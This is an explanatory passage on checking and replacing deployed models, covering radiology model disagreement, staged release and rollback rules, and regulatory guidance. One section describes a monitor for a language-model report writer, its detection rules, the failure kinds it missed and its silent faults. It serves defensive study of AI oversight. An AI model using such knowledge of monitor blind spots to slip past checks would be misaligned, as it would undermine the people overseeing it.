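The disputed scans show which model is better, but not whether it is good enough, because they leave out the errors both models make. To estimate those errors, the network needs the random sample of agreements. Suppose radiologists re-read 500 of the 9,400 scans on which the models agree and find both models wrong on 10, or 2%. That implies about 188 shared errors among the 9,400.

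| | Scans | Old model wrong | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Models agree (estimate) | 9,400 | 188 | 188 |
| Total | 10,000 | 588 (5.9%) | 388 (3.9%) |

Counting only the disputed scans would put the new model's error rate at 2%, about half the estimated rate. That estimate is rough, because ten errors in 500 scans are compatible with about 90 to 340 shared errors, which puts the new model's error rate between 2.9% and 5.4%.

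A random sample is especially poor at finding missed bleeds. If both models missed the same 20 bleeds, a sample of 500 would contain only one on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. If radiologists read every scan anyway, the hospital can search their reports for bleeds that neither model flagged.

### Keeping the old model as a check

The old model's warnings become less useful on the day the new model takes over, even though neither model has changed. Before the switch, 400 of the 600 disagreements point to an error in the output that radiologists use. Afterward, only 200 do. Precision falls from 67% to 33%, and recall falls from 68% to 52%. The hospital should tell its radiologists to expect this, or they may conclude that the system has broken.

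Successive versions of a product are also likely to share errors, because developers tend to reuse training data, labels and methods. If the errors in the example were independent, both models would be wrong on about 23 scans instead of 188, and the old model would catch 94% of the new one's errors. Banks face the same problem, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises them to assess the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods.

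A model from another developer might catch more errors, but it would take more work to add. CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, warns that development effort grows with the number of models. The old version already exists, so using it as a check takes little extra work, even if it isn't the best check.

Updating every model at once removes much of this protection. Suppose a labeling mistake in recent data trains models to ignore small bleeds. If the hospital retrains both the primary and the checking model on that data, they will miss the same bleeds, and the fall in disagreement will look like an improvement. It is safer to update one model and leave the other unchanged until the release is complete. If disagreement then jumps, the hospital also knows which model to examine first.

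### Retraining, alerting and rolling back

The November 2026 study *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested a similar procedure as a fixed set of rules. The system retrains its model only if three conditions hold:

- A statistical detector reports a change in the data.
- Correct answers are available for at least 70% of the cases in the training period.
- The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points.

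If the detector reports a change but another condition fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

A retrained model first handles 20% of cases, until 300 of them have known answers. It then handles all cases until another 600 have known answers, while the old model keeps making predictions for comparison. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one is more than 3 percentage points less accurate, if it does worse than always predicting the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted. To stay in use, the new model must also reach a *z* of at least 1 on the cases where exactly one model is right. This is a weak test, since an equally accurate model would pass it about one time in six.

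Before correct answers arrive, the researchers' system aborts a release over disagreement only if the new model also gives the same answer for every case while the old model's answers still vary. They rejected rolling back whenever disagreement is high because, if the relation between inputs and outcomes reverses, a correct new model will disagree with the outdated one on nearly every case.

They simulated these rules on 13 streams of data, including flight delays, electricity prices and forest types. Five streams contained artificial changes or corrupted data. The correct answer for each case arrived 800 cases later. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

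When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction in the score, policies that simply retrained frequently had or tied for the best score on every stream. Removing the staged check, and with it the rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. On the flight data, the gain was equivalent to correcting about 3% of all predictions. The check often rejected new models that would have helped, so the system kept using an outdated one.

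The full procedure did better when each retraining carried a large penalty, measured in wrong predictions. On four streams, it beat scheduled retraining, retraining after every detected change, and doing nothing over some range of penalties. For one of the forest streams, that range was 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions per retraining. The procedure also led to fewer unnecessary retrainings. On a stream with one abrupt artificial change, it retrained 60 times before the change across 30 runs, compared with 510 times when retraining followed every detection.

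Rollback didn't help on a stream with subtly corrupted data, where the researchers most expected it to. After the corruption began, the system rolled back at least one poorly performing model in 22 of 30 runs. It still scored far below the policy that retrained after every detection, by the equivalent of almost 5% of all predictions.

These results don't show that hospitals should skip staged release. The score treats every error as equally bad, so a few severe injuries would barely lower a new model's score. Retraining, which requires expert labels and new tests, probably also costs a hospital far more than one ordinary error. But the study does show that staging has a drawback when the old model is getting worse. At the default settings, a full cycle takes about 6,400 cases, or nearly two years at Esbjerg's volume. A hospital whose detector is failing should stop using it and read scans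 in order of arrival while it tests a replacement.

The best settings also varied between streams. Sending the new model 10% of cases instead of 20% in the first stage clearly raised the score on one stream and clearly lowered it on another. Automatic rollback is also risky in medicine because it can restore a model that the hospital replaced for a known fault. The researchers recommend keeping a person involved in such decisions.

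### Testing the monitor silently too

A warning system can itself be faulty, so it needs a silent trial before anyone acts on its warnings. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, ran such a trial on a monitor for a language-model system that writes reports. The monitor looks for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible text, such as an error page that became a report about a "platform crisis". Five fixed rules search the text for suspicious patterns. If any rule finds a match, a language model examines the report, and the monitor discards any finding that doesn't include an exact quotation from the report.

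On the day Wu connected the monitor, one rule wrongly flagged a star rating as meaningless repetition. About ten sources used the same rating format, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the 26-day silent trial that followed produced no alarms.

Wu set the monitor's passing criteria in advance: no recurring false alarms left unfixed, low running costs, and either a confirmed detection or a period without alarms. After it passed, its alarms could affect quality scores and alert a person. It raised none in the 12 days of live use that Wu recorded. Its live precision is therefore undefined, and Wu reports it as undefined rather than claiming that the monitor made no mistakes.

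A monitor that raises no alarms may be missing failures. In tests on stored examples, Wu's fixed rules caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds. The 26 days without an alarm are also limited evidence about false alarms, because by the 3/*n* bound they rule out only a false-alarm rate above roughly one day in nine.

Wu found ten silent failures in the monitor. The setting meant to make it live had no effect because the program never loaded the file containing it. After Wu fixed this, according to the reports, the monitor's findings affected the quality scores, but the system added the findings too late to change anything. As with the Boeing 737 MAX alert, people could believe the monitor was working when it wasn't.

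Wu checked that each rule worked by switching it off and confirming that the monitor then missed the failure the rule was meant to catch. A hospital that already tests its warnings with known disagreements can similarly disconnect the checking model in a test system and confirm that the warning stops.

### When only one version can act

A hospital can split scans between a new model and an old one, but two programs can't control the same robot arm at the same time. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies upgrades to a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each new version first goes through checks and isolated tests. It then receives the same inputs as the current version but controls only a parallel simulation. If it passes, it takes over the arm, and the system monitors it for problems that call for a rollback.

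About 40% of the faults that the system detected before it handed control to a new version appeared only in the parallel run. The isolated tests missed every case in which a new version kept retrying a task under live timing. The table shows the results after six rounds of upgrades, averaged over 15 runs.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Unsafe upgrade activated |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% |
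| Immediate upgrades | 72.9% | 60% |
| Staged upgrades | 67.4% | 0% |

In a test by Qin and colleagues, staged upgrades gained an average of 1.9 percentage points over no upgrades, while immediate upgrades gained 7.4. These averages suggest that staging loses most of the benefit of upgrading, although Qin and colleagues conclude that it keeps most of it. The results varied a lot between runs, so the true loss could be smaller or larger. In another test, the system caught every faulty version but also seems to have rejected more than half of the harmless ones.

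Rollback is also harder for a robot. When the researchers added disturbances such as sensor noise or delayed movements, it restored safe operation in only about 80% of attempts. Since even a successful rollback can't undo damage, a new version should start with tasks that the robot can safely interrupt, away from people. An owner of many robots can also install the new version on just a few at first.

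### What regulators require

In the United States, manufacturers normally need new FDA authorization for a significant change to a medical device. The agency's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices describes an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists its planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance covers performance tests, information for users and monitoring of devices in use, but it requires neither a staged release nor a second model. Because it is addressed to manufacturers, a hospital that wants to compare versions may have to negotiate with its supplier to keep the old one running.

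Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data for as long as those systems are in use. Article 15 mentions redundancy, including backup plans, as one possible way to make a system robust. A second model is therefore optional, and the Act doesn't require providers to release updates in stages. These obligations don't yet apply to AI in medical devices.

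Bank supervisors' 2011 guidance came closer than their current guidance to recommending the comparison described here. It advised banks that adjust a model to test both the original and adjusted versions against real outcomes. The April 2026 replacement recommends comparing a model's outputs with outcomes but no longer describes testing both versions. It calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by independent experts, not testing against a rival, or "challenger", model. It lists comparison with other models only as one possible validation method.

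The guidance includes something similar to a staged release. Banks normally validate a model before its first use. If they urgently need it sooner, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, but doesn't ask for a parallel run. The guidance isn't enforceable in itself, although supervisors can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

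The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which leaves banks to choose their own controls for them. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to request information on AI models, including these two kinds.
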